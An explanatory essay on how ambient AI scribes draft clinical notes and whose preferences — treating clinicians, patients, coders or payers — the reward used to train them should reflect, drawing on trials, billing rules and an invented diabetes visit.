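# Whose interests a clinical note serves when a language model writes it

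## What a clinical note is for, and how a language model comes to write it

A clinical note is the written record of a medical visit or hospital stay, signed by the clinician responsible for the patient. It covers what the patient reported, what the examination and tests found, how the clinician interprets this information, and what should happen next. Until recently, the doctor or someone typing for the doctor wrote the note. Now software often writes the first draft. An ambient scribe is a program that records the conversation in the consulting room and uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft the note. The clinician then corrects and signs it.

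Ambient scribes have spread fast, though the available figures count different things. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using record software from Epic, the country's largest supplier, had adopted a scribe by June 2025. Three products made up more than 80% of the installations. Hospitals counted as adopters if their parent system had installed a scribe or was still installing one, so the figure reflects purchasing decisions more than use by doctors. A 2026 survey of health systems, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, put adoption of AI note-taking at 68%.

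Individual doctors have been slower to adopt AI than their employers. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians said they used AI in their own practice for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20%. A determined employer can achieve much wider use. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 4,800 clinicians at the Cleveland Clinic, a large Ohio hospital group, had used a scribe across 3.5 million visits a little over a year after its launch. Several of the co-authors work for Ambience Healthcare, which sells the scribe.

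### An invented visit

In this invented visit, a 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes sees her doctor. She has one mildly low kidney result, an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) of 55. The eGFR is calculated from a blood test and estimates how well the kidneys filter; doctors treat a value under 60 as reduced. She mentions that she skips tablets because of their cost. She also says she drinks more since her husband died, and asks the doctor to leave that out of the note. The doctor starts no kidney treatment.

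Chronic kidney disease requires an abnormality that lasts at least three months, so one eGFR result of 55 cannot establish it. If the value stayed there for three months, she would have the disease at a moderate stage. If the next test came back at 70, the first result might have reflected only dehydration. What was known that day supports writing "eGFR 55, repeat" in the note, but not "chronic kidney disease". The tablets and the drinking raise a different problem, because both are true and the open question is who should read about them.

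### Who reads the note

Doctors developed clinical notes to track a patient's condition and to tell the rest of the care team what they were thinking and doing, according to the American College of Physicians' position paper *Clinical documentation in the 21st century* (2015). Other parties later added their own requirements.

Treatment still depends heavily on the medical record. In *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record*, Berg and Bowker (1996) imagined an oncologist on her first shift on a Dutch cancer ward, meeting a patient with recurrent Hodgkin's disease. She can see that he is ill and can guess that the outlook is poor, but she will do nothing until she has read his record of about 120 pages. Doctors on such a ward orient themselves by reading the last few progress notes, where a colleague has summarized the case in a line or two that an outsider wouldn't understand. For the woman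 with diabetes, the equivalent line is the one about the tablets. A doctor who sees high blood sugar next month and doesn't know that she is skipping doses may well prescribe more medication that she can't afford.

Patients can read their notes too, which makes the notes harder to write. US federal rules under the 21st Century Cures Act give patients access to their records, mostly through a web portal. Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, analysed 484 comments from clinicians' forums on Reddit and found a "dual-audience" problem, in which colleagues want the writer's clinical reasoning in compressed form and patients want something clear and humane. The commenters thought that machine drafts served neither very well. Forum comments can't show how common a view is, but a sentence about a widow's drinking, for example, is hard to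 write for both readers.

The note is also used for billing. A coder, who may be a person or a program, turns it into standard codes for the diagnoses and services. The payer, the insurer or public programme that covers the bill, may ask for the note to check whether it supports those codes.

Finally, a court may read the record. According to a 1979 textbook for record keepers that Berg and Bowker quote, the entries in a record, as a legal document, must show that the patient needed a service, got the correct one, and got it in the proper manner from the proper person. Berg and Bowker add that the same account satisfies the insurance company. The prospect of such readers affects what people write long before any lawsuit. Nurses may skip a blood pressure reading on a stable patient and copy yesterday's figure into today's column. Junior doctors ask a nurse what to prescribe, then fill in the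 order form as if the instruction were theirs. Berg and Bowker see this as the ordinary way staff reconcile what happened with what ought to have happened, not as lying.

### Garfinkel's good reasons for bad records

Almost everyone who uses clinical records for their own purposes finds them poor. Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked why in a 1967 chapter, later published in German as *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000).

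His team wanted to use the files of the university's psychiatric outpatient clinic to learn how it chose which applicants to treat. The team had sociology graduates go through 661 cases and let them infer what the files left unstated. Even so, occupation was missing in 56% of cases and education in 61%, though the patient's sex was nearly always available and age was available in 91%. Of 47 items about dealings between applicants and staff, 18 had answers in about 90% of cases, and another 20 in 30% or fewer.

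Garfinkel thought carelessness was the least interesting explanation for gaps in clinical records. Some gaps exist because staff can see a patient's age and sex at a glance but need interview time to get a job history. Others come from caution, because staff can't predict when a superior will use the file to check up on them, and they know that frankness can harm their careers. On standard forms, a conscientious clinician may also have to tick yes or no when he knows that either answer distorts the case.

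Garfinkel argues mainly that a clinic's file can be read in two ways. An outsider reads it *actuarially*, like a ledger of instalment payments. The terms are standard, anybody with the instructions can follow it, and a missing entry is a mistake. The clinic's own staff read it *contractually*. Garfinkel used "contract" loosely, to mean the understanding by which a patient puts herself in the clinic's hands and the clinic owes her proper treatment. If somebody later demands an account of the case, staff can use the fragments in the file to assemble one in which both sides did what they were supposed to do. Nobody can specify a complete file, because nobody knows beforehand what the demand will be. Staff also fill in a good deal from their knowledge of the patient, of one another and of how the clinic runs. A file can therefore work well for the people who keep it even if it fails as a dataset.

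Garfinkel's evidence came from one psychiatric clinic's paper files. He claimed that the contractual reading took priority whenever the clinic decided what to keep, not that it was the most frequent reading. Still, his argument bears directly on software that writes notes. An ambient scribe can add a sentence with almost no extra effort, so there should be fewer gaps that exist only because filling them took effort. But a program working from a transcript cannot tell a gap that a clinician would leave out of caution or tact from an oversight, unless somebody has built in a rule about it. The widow's request is a gap of this kind.

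### From the recording to the bill

An AI scribe's training shapes its notes to somebody's preferences before it records any visits. Developers train language models on large amounts of general text, and can then train them further on transcripts paired with finished notes. The model learns what a note should contain from the people who wrote those notes. If doctors padded them to satisfy an insurer, the model learns the padding. Developers can also collect preference labels, where somebody marks the better of two drafts for the same visit, and train the model to write more like the preferred drafts. The person choosing might be a family doctor, a medical coder or a contractor with a checklist, and they probably wouldn't all pick the same drafts.

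*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how a visit becomes a transcript. A microphone in a phone or computer picks up the sound, and the device converts it to numbers. Speech recognition software turns the numbers into text, and a further step labels who said what. Errors carry into later steps, so a wrong label can turn the doctor's question into something the patient reported. Anything nobody said aloud, including gestures, unspoken examination findings and the doctor's private suspicions, is missing from the transcript and every later step.

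Clinicians have noticed this and changed how they talk. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a study of an English pilot, found that doctors adjusted their speech so that the software would capture their reasoning. The 17 family physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* also spoke to the patient and the scribe at once. A doctor who says aloud that a kidney number is a little low and needs repeating is, in effect, dictating part of the note.

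Next the language model writes the draft by predicting a likely continuation of the text, adding it, and repeating until the note is finished. The prediction depends on the transcript and on instructions about the note the vendor or hospital wants. These instructions (the prompt, and the template with its headings) are the most direct way for a preference to enter the note. "List every condition the conversation supports" and "keep to what the next doctor needs" will produce different notes from the same transcript. Cresswell and colleagues found that general practice and hospital clinics differed enough in the purpose and format of their notes to make templates hard to develop and validate. Users also keep changing the templates after the purchase. At the Cleveland Clinic, requests for custom physical examination templates were among the most common questions to the support desk.

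The draft then reaches the clinician, who is supposed to check it against memory. Drafts go wrong by omission, when something that mattered in the visit is missing, and by fabrication (many papers call it "hallucination"), when a statement has no support in the visit or the record. In one case from *One note in three* (2026), a doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the idea, but the note recorded the splint as applied. Clinicians also express preferences through their edits, and a vendor that keeps the edits can train on them. Kuhn lists the use of recordings and drafts for model training among the things patients may reasonably want to know about. Edits are ambiguous evidence, though, since a doctor may leave a sentence alone because it is good or because they are running late.

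Signing the draft makes the clinician answerable for it. As one forum commenter in Atiku and Olakotan's study wrote, "as soon as you hit sign, that hallucination becomes your responsibility."

Once the note is signed, it is used to bill for the visit. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes this stage in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026). Coders review the signed note along with other documents and assign the codes that go on the insurance claim. AI tools that suggest codes to them are already in wide use, and newer ones may assign codes with no person involved. The payer can accept the claim, audit it, or reduce it. Audits can also affect how later notes are written, since a hospital that loses money on a certain kind of note has a strong reason to change its templates. According to GAO, some scribes don't store the recording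 or the transcript, which limits the ability of auditors or anyone else to check a note against the visit. Kuhn points out that these records may become relevant in litigation if a vendor or hospital does keep them.

The preferences of whoever buys the scribe also govern all of this from outside. Merlino and colleagues describe joint groups of clinic and vendor staff who ran the Cleveland rollout. One group reviewed and ranked users' feedback. Another, from the department that manages billing and collections, identified and evaluated the measures of the product's value. Doctors, IT staff and revenue staff all took part, but the account mentions no patients.

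### What a fuller note is worth, and to whom

In the United States, the note largely determines what the clinician, the hospital or the insurer can collect, and the rules differ for each. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) describes the main payment arrangements.

Under fee-for-service, the payer pays for each visit or procedure. Office visits are coded by evaluation and management (E/M) level, and higher levels have higher prices. For most office visits, the level depends on either the clinician's time or the complexity of the decisions, which depends on the problems addressed, the information reviewed and the risk of the treatment. Payment schedules express prices in relative value units (RVUs). Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, assigns each service units for the clinician's work, the practice's running costs and malpractice insurance, adjusts them for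 local costs, and multiplies the total by a dollar amount. Many employers also use the work units to set doctors' pay. When a fuller note supports a higher level, the clinician or the health system directly earns more.

For each hospital stay, Medicare instead pays the hospital a lump sum based on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), and complications can move the patient into a higher-paying group. For example, the hospital can receive more for a pneumonia stay if the record also documents an acute kidney injury.

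Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, and Medicare pays them an amount per member that doesn't depend on how much care the member uses. To stop plans from avoiding sick people, Medicare adjusts the amount by a risk score that it calculates from the member's recorded diagnoses, which is called risk adjustment. If the base payment were $1,000 a month (a made-up figure), a diagnosis that raised the score from 1.0 to 1.1 would bring the plan another $100 a month. The doctor who wrote the note gets none of this money unless the contract with the plan shares it.

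The woman in the invented visit is too young for Medicare unless she qualifies through disability. If the same note were written seven years later, the words "chronic kidney disease" could be worth money to her insurer, even if her kidneys were no worse and nobody was treating them.

A fuller note can still be an honest one. Dai and colleagues stress that busy clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions or understate how complex a decision was. This can lead to undercoding, which is billing for less than the facts support, and a scribe may simply correct it. Upcoding is billing for a more severe diagnosis or a more complex service than the facts support. Upcoding and the correction of undercoding both lead to higher codes on claims, so payers have started to push back on rising bills without always knowing which is the cause.

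### Reward

Developers train an AI system to raise a score called the reward, which here rates how good a note is. Software can also use this kind of score to write five drafts and keep the best, and a hospital can use it to test five products and buy one. Reward specification is the choice of what the score measures and how much each part counts.

The weights can decide the matter by themselves. Suppose a developer scores drafts on only two things, usefulness to the next doctor (*D*) and acceptability to the patient (*P*), each between 0 and 1, and combines them as

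*R* = *wD* + (1 − *w*)*P*

where *w* is the weight on the doctor's side. One draft of the invented visit mentions the drinking and scores *D* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.4. Another leaves it out and scores *D* = 0.6 and *P* = 0.8. The first draft gets 0.4 + 0.5*w*, the second 0.8 − 0.2*w*, and the first wins whenever *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The scores are made up, but the structure isn't. Two developers could agree on every fact about the visit, and on how well each draft serves each reader, and still train models that treat the widow's request in opposite ways.

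If the score also included a billing term that rose with the value of the codes a note supports, and nothing in the score penalised weak evidence, "chronic kidney disease" would score higher than "eGFR 55, repeat".

A developer can also end up weighting people's preferences in a way that nobody chose. If a company tunes its scribe to minimise the number of edits, it gives all the weight to the preferences of the clinicians who do the editing, and the patient's preferences count only as far as a clinician acts on them before signing.

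## The view that the note should serve the treating clinician

The most traditional view is that a note should serve the clinician who treats the patient. Its supporters start from authorship, since whoever signs the note is responsible for it. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes documentation as central to medico-legal accountability and lists liability for AI-assisted notes among the unsettled questions.

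Clinicians also use the note to think. A doctor who writes "probably viral, can't rule out pneumonia" has recorded what to look for if the patient comes back worse. Such hedging conveys the competing diagnoses, guides the next test and helps clinicians avoid settling on an answer too early, according to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The next clinician relies on the same words. Berg and Bowker's oncologist, new to the ward, needed a colleague's judgement far more than a complete account of what people said.

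Paul Lukac, who led one of the two trials below, says in UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* that doctors often spend two hours on paperwork for every hour of patient care. According to the same release, burnout affects nearly half of US doctors and is linked to staff shortages and medical errors. If that is right, a note that saves the clinician work also helps patients, because a less exhausted doctor makes fewer mistakes.

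Supporters of this view can add that the clinician is the only reader who was both present at the visit and trained to judge what mattered in it. A coder or an insurer knows the visit only through the note. So if one person's preferences must stand in for everyone's, the clinician's seem the safest choice.

### Two trials of time and burnout

Two randomised trials published in NEJM AI in late 2025 tested whether scribes relieve the burden. The larger one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), ran at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for two months from November 2024. The researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes.

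Nabla users' average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The usual-care group's fell by 18 seconds, from 4:22 to 4:04. DAX users improved by only 1.7% more than usual care, which would be a little over 20 seconds in total if they started from a similar baseline. The table shows each product's effect relative to usual care, with 95% confidence intervals.

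| Measure | Nabla | DAX |
|---|---|---|
| Time per note | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) |
| Mini-Z survey of burnout, stress and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |

UCLA Health summarizes the burnout result as an improvement of about 7% with either product. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits (33.5% for DAX and 29.5% for Nabla), so the averages probably understate a scribe's effect in the visits where doctors use it.

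In the table, DAX users saved almost no time, yet they felt at least as much better as Nabla users did. The intervals overlap too much to rank the two products on wellbeing, but the pattern doesn't fit the simple explanation that scribes reduce burnout by saving time. The leaders of a five-centre comparison of adopters and non-adopters similarly told RheumNow that modest time savings were unlikely to explain the whole change in burnout. Perhaps talking to a patient is less tiring without typing. Enthusiasm could also explain some of the effect, because doctors in a trial like this always know whether they have a scribe, and they report their own wellbeing. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the preprint of the UCLA trial, reports that the team recruited through leadership referrals and department-wide emails, which probably drew in people who wanted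 to try a scribe.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports the second trial, which tested a scribe from the company Abridge at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The trial randomised 66 clinicians, 48 of them physicians and the rest nurse practitioners and physician assistants, into three waves of 22, 21 and 23. The waves got the scribe in weeks 1, 7 and 13 of the 24-week trial, and clinicians who were still waiting served as the comparison group. Abridge provided no funding.

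The trial had two main outcomes, both measured on five-point scales. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for work exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points (95% interval 0.25 to 0.62). The share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. The other outcome, professional fulfilment, rose by 0.14 points (interval 0.004 to 0.28). Although that interval just excludes zero, the rise wasn't significant under the stricter threshold the researchers used because they were testing two outcomes. The share with high fulfilment still rose from 25.8% to 41.5%.

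Clinicians spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes, or about 22 minutes, and the reduction remained when Afshar and Baumann removed extreme values. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day in the initial analysis, but when they excluded the top 3% of observations, the drop shrank to 0.19 hours and was no longer statistically significant. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* nevertheless gives the saving in documentation time as 30 minutes a day.

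Both trials are better evidence than the earlier before-and-after studies. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of participants with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but there was no comparison group. UCLA's usual-care doctors got 18 seconds faster without a scribe, and without a control group, researchers would credit that kind of change to the software.

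Clinicians do seem to benefit from scribes, though the benefit is clearer in how they feel than in how long they work. Afshar and Baumann also interviewed ten of their participants, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the software went away. But both trials compared having a scribe with not having one, rather than a scribe tuned to clinicians' preferences with one tuned to anybody else's. A doctor could be just as relieved by a draft that left out something the patient needed. The case for rewarding a model according to clinicians' preferences therefore depends on what the model would learn from them.

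### Turning clinicians' choices into a reward

The direct method is to collect preference labels from clinicians. People are much more consistent at choosing between two drafts than at giving marks out of ten. The developer then looks for a reward *r*, a number for each draft, that explains the choices. The usual assumption is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two drafts have equal rewards, the formula predicts a coin toss. A lead of 1 point means that clinicians pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points means about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing.

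The developer fits *r* by making the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log sigmoid(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)) over all the labelled pairs. The less probable a choice was under *r*, the more it changes *r*. The developer then trains the note-writing model to produce drafts that score highly under *r*.

Disagreement among the labellers gets lost in the second stage. Suppose 70% of clinicians prefer a draft of the invented visit that mentions the widow's drinking. The best-fitting score gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. If the developer then pushes the model hard towards high scores, the model will mention the drinking in nearly every note of this kind, rather than in 70%. The formula has no term for who the labellers were, so the same procedure would fit a different *r* to coders' choices.

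An early example shows how much depends on the labellers' instructions. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2, an openly released Meta model that was small and weak by current standards, to write notes from doctor–patient dialogues. After the model had some preliminary training, three internal medicine physicians picked the best and worst drafts from sets of three. They had instructions to judge accuracy against the conversation, ignore errors of medical knowledge, and choose "from a clinician's perspective", according to which note would help them most.

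The team used a shortcut called direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It defines the reward of a draft as

*r*(A) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A))

where π(A) is the probability that the model being trained would write draft A, π₀(A) is the same probability before this stage of training, and β is a constant. A draft's reward is then a measure of how much likelier the model has become to write it. Putting this into the formula for preferences gives a loss that the developer can minimise directly, making the physicians' favourites likelier and their rejects less likely.

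Three other physicians then rated the notes without knowing who had written each one. In 90.4% of evaluations, they rated the model's notes acceptable or better on accuracy, completeness and readiness for use. For the assessment and plan, which gives the doctor's reasoning and next steps, the model's notes scored slightly higher than the physician-written ones on readiness but slightly lower on accuracy. The team didn't test these differences for significance. In the scoring guide, the team had also told the raters that the best note might be the one needing the fewest edits, even if it contained a minor error. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may tolerate small inaccuracies in exchange for less editing. That is a real preference of the treating clinician, and a model trained with a reward based on this view would learn it.

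### Learning from edits

Labelling took more time than any other step in building Wang and colleagues' model, even though they had only 147 dialogues to label. A company that stores each draft alongside its signed note gets similar data without a separate labelling step, because the signed note is in effect the version preferred over the draft. The company can also skip the comparison and train the model to imitate signed notes.

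*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines what such training would teach. Several of the researchers work at Abridge, and the two lead authors did the study as interns there. The team started with 30,000 real visits from more than 50 specialties, taken from a commercial scribe, and compared each draft assessment and plan with its edited version. A language model split the differences into "atomic" edits, each the smallest change that serves a single intention of the clinician, such as correcting a dose.

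They then sorted the edits in three ways. The first was whether an edit changed the medical content (clinical) or only the format or style (non-clinical). The second was whether the model's input supported the edit (grounded) or not (ungrounded). If the doctor in the invented visit looked at the woman's ankles, said nothing, and later typed "no ankle swelling", the edit would be true but ungrounded. The third was whether the edit reflected what clinicians in general would want (global) or one clinician's habits, such as bullet points or a favourite abbreviation (personal).

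The researchers estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. The estimate is rough. A language model flagged 57% of notes, and one researcher checked 20 visits and judged 80% of the flags correct. But even a much lower rate would be a problem for training. A model trained to imitate "no ankle swelling" learns only that similar notes usually contain such a line, and it will write the line for patients whose ankles nobody examined.

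Real edits are private, so for the training experiment the team built an artificial set from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each drafted summaries of hospital stays. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, played the clinician and edited each draft to match first the content and then the style of the summary a real clinician had written for that stay. The team trained each small model on three versions of the edited summaries: one with all the edits, one with the ungrounded edits undone, and one with both the ungrounded and the personal edits undone.

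Training on all the edits made the summaries more like clinicians' own but less accurate. Overlap in medical concepts, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.229 to 0.359 for Gemma, from 0.253 to 0.380 for Qwen and from 0.290 to 0.363 for Llama. Accuracy against the patient's earlier notes, scored on a five-point scale, fell from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma, from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen and from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama. Undoing the ungrounded edits before training kept much of the gain in overlap with little or no loss of accuracy.

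Eight nurse practitioners checked the result on ten hospital stays. They found the untrained model's summary better grounded than the summary from the model trained on all edits for eight of the stays. The model trained without ungrounded edits did at least as well as the untrained model for nine stays, and for six when the personal edits were also undone. Ten cases are very few, but they agree with the automatic scores on the main finding.

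The split between global and personal edits is less well supported. The software that sorted the edits agreed with experts in only 13 of 25 cases, which is about chance if the two kinds were equally common, and the experts were unanimous in just 16. Jeong and colleagues also found that undoing the personal edits removed some of the resemblance to clinicians' summaries, so some of those edits were probably useful. Global edits are also hard to treat as a neutral standard, because "global" here means common to clinicians, and an edit that every doctor would make counts as global even if every patient would object to it.

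### What a hurried reader leaves alone

A log of edits records only what someone noticed and thought worth changing, often at the end of a long clinic. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some clinicians systematically restructure their drafts while others may accept them almost unchanged. Clinicians also miss some errors in the drafts they sign, and the log leaves those out.

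The log of corrections should miss omissions more often than fabrications. A doctor may spot a fabricated splint because it is on the screen, but has to remember the visit to notice a missing sentence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a batch of drafts contains 20 fabrications and 20 important omissions, and that clinicians fix 16 of the fabrications and 6 of the omissions. The log would then show nearly three times as many fabrications as omissions. A model trained on it would learn that leaving out a doubtful sentence is safer than including it.

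Some evidence suggests that clinicians do better than this. Physicians in the UCLA trial named omissions among the most common inaccuracies they saw, so they were catching at least some of them. Clinicians also inserted 165,939 new sentences across the 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections that Zhou and colleagues studied. That number isn't a count of repaired omissions, because the method treated a heavily reworded sentence as one deletion and one insertion, and Jeong and colleagues' estimate implies that many additions contain information the scribe could not have recorded.

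Clinicians edit facts more than style, so the critics overstate their other worry, that edits mostly teach a model to sound agreeable. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 200 visits, the most common edits concerned orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), medications (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Language style accounted for only 7.2%.

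Hedging, however, is hard to classify as either fact or style. Zhou and colleagues found that clinicians rewriting passages added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of it from 3,135. The most common swap was "likely" to "possibly". Part of the increase may be an artefact, because the rewritten passages were about 43% longer on average and the researchers' list of hedging terms includes common words such as "or" and "if". But in earlier interviews, which Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians said that a phrase such as "low suspicion" can serve as legal protection. A change from "likely" to "possibly" might make the note more accurate or only protect the doctor legally, and the log doesn't show which.

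Defenders of edits reply, with good reason, that no other source of data is nearly as large. Three physicians labelling 147 dialogues can't represent 50 specialties, and labellers who read invented conversations have no patient to worry about. A clinician who edits a note was at the visit and has to sign the note. Jeong and colleagues also showed that a developer can find a known fault in the data and remove much of the harm it causes.

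That reply works only for edits that clinicians made and that shouldn't have been used for training, because a filter can't supply corrections that nobody made. The MIMIC-III experiment can't settle the matter either, because its simulated clinician was under no time pressure. GPT-5.5 was given the finished summary and told to add whatever the draft lacked, so omission repairs made up between 23% and 32% of its editing operations. To learn how much less often real clinicians repair omissions, a developer would have to pay someone to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, which some scribes don't keep.

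### The note this reward would favour

For the woman with diabetes, a reward built from clinicians' preferences would probably lead the model to write the kidney result correctly, as "eGFR 55, repeat". That entry is short, useful to the next doctor and easy to defend. A doctor who has to defend the note has no reason to want an unsupported diagnosis in it, and Guo and colleagues list expressing diagnostic certainty among the main purposes of edits.

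The skipped tablets are less certain to stay in the note. If the draft mentions them, most clinicians would keep the line, because it explains next month's blood sugar. If the draft leaves them out and the doctor is running late, the doctor may sign anyway, and the note will then enter the training data as a good example. The view doesn't recommend this omission, since the doctor who sees the patient next month is also a treating clinician and badly needs that line. But the reward comes from the doctor who signed the note while running late.

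Whether the drinking stays in the note depends on how the developer collects preferences. Physicians comparing drafts under instructions like Wang and colleagues' would probably prefer the one that mentions it, since alcohol matters in diabetes and they never met the widow. Her own doctor might remember the request and delete the sentence. If the sorting software then tagged that deletion as the doctor's personal habit, a developer who undoes personal edits would restore the sentence before training on the note.

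## The view that the note should serve the patient

People who think the note should serve the patient would start with the widow's request. The note is about her, and its mistakes mainly harm her. If it lists the wrong dose, the doctor may face a complaint, but the patient is the one who takes it.

She may also pay part of the bill that the note supports. Many US insurance plans have a deductible, an amount members must pay for care each year before the plan starts paying. If the woman hasn't reached hers, and a fuller note moves her visit from a $130 billing level to a $190 one (invented prices), she pays the extra $60, and she is already skipping tablets to save money.

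Patients are also well placed to check a note, because they were at the visit and, unlike the doctor, don't have twenty others to confuse it with.

### How patients came to read their notes

Until recently, few patients saw what their doctors wrote about them. In 2010, health systems in Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Washington State opened their visit notes to 20,000 patients as an experiment. The practice became known as "open notes", and the movement to spread it as OpenNotes. Ten years later, *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reported that more than 44 million patients had access to their notes.

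The Cures Act rules then turned the practice into a right. They forbid "information blocking", which roughly means doing something likely to interfere with access to electronic health information when no listed exception applies. The rules have covered clinical notes since April 2021, so a hospital that delays releasing a finished note without a recognised reason risks breaking them. Many hospitals therefore release notes to the portal as soon as the clinician signs them. A doctor can withhold a note to prevent harm, but when patients ask for their own records, the danger has to be to someone's life or physical safety, and expecting the patient to be upset isn't enough.

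### What patients found before scribes

Bell and colleagues ran their survey in 2017, before ambient scribes, so it gives a baseline for notes that people wrote. They invited 136,815 patients at the three health systems from the 2010 experiment. Of the 29,656 who responded, 22,889 had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about errors. Among these readers, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, not counting typing errors. Of those who had, 32.4% called the worst one somewhat serious and 9.9% very serious, so about 9% of all the readers reported a mistake they considered at least somewhat serious.

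The 21.1% is a share of patients, not of notes, and half of the readers had seen four or more notes. Only about a fifth of the invited patients responded, and nobody checked their reports against the visits. Still, the descriptions are specific. Bell and colleagues sorted 356 accounts of very serious mistakes, which most often concerned diagnoses (27.5%), medical history (23.9%) and medications or allergies (14.0%). One patient found an infusion dose wrong by a factor of ten. In 24 accounts, the patient said the clinician had documented something that never happened at the visit, such as a discussion of an injection's risks. If those patients were right, doctors were already signing notes with fabricated content well before language models could write them.

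Smaller surveys give lower figures. *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* found that 17.8% of 445 patients had noticed errors in their records, and *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* found that 12.4% of 210 had. Patients in mental health care report errors much more often. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a national survey in Sweden, half of the 3,131 respondents in the mental health group reported an error and about a third reported an omission. Roughly four in ten respondents who found a problem did nothing about it, whether or not they were in that group.

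A fair test of scribes would compare answers to the same questions from patients whose doctors use one and similar patients whose doctors don't. Surveys of attitudes are a weaker substitute. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone, a New York health system, who had already had a visit with a scribe. While 63.1% were comfortable with the software writing routine notes, only 42.7% were comfortable with it helping on treatment plans and 30.1% with it helping on diagnoses. These results show how patients feel about the tool, but give little evidence of whether they would recognise themselves in its notes.

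Notes written by a language model can serve some patients badly. In Atiku and Olakotan's forum threads, one person, writing as a patient with an accent, had been in hospital with disseminated zoster, a widespread form of shingles. The scribe wrote a passage about HIV and how it might have been transmitted, and nobody corrected it. This is a single anecdote, but it fits a known weakness of speech recognition. In *Beyond human ears*, Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) cite studies in which speech recognition made more errors with Black speakers than with White ones, and they expect similar trouble for patients with limited English.

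### Kidneys, drinking and the price of tablets

In the invented visit, the kidney result is the easiest of the three disputes to settle. "eGFR 55, repeat" is exact but means nothing to most people. "One blood test suggested that your kidneys are filtering a little less well than expected, so we'll repeat it" is clear, but it omits the number the next doctor needs to tell whether the second test is better or worse. The note can include both if its readers will accept the extra length, or the software can write the patient a separate summary.

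Plain wording causes more trouble when it changes the meaning. Doctors use "chronic" to mean long-lasting, but many patients take it to mean "severe". "Can't rule out cancer" is useful to a colleague but may worry the patient for days. If a developer rewarded reassuring drafts, the model would learn to leave out the uncertainty, and the patient would be worse off once a new doctor relied on the note.

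The drinking is a harder case because the woman made a specific request about it. Alcohol affects blood sugar and mixes badly with some diabetes drugs, so a doctor who doesn't know about it may prescribe less safely. But an entry about drinking can stay in the record after the patient has stopped. One of Bell and colleagues' respondents had been sober for six years but was still recorded as a social drinker, and new doctors believed the record. Another was in recovery but still listed as an active drug user.

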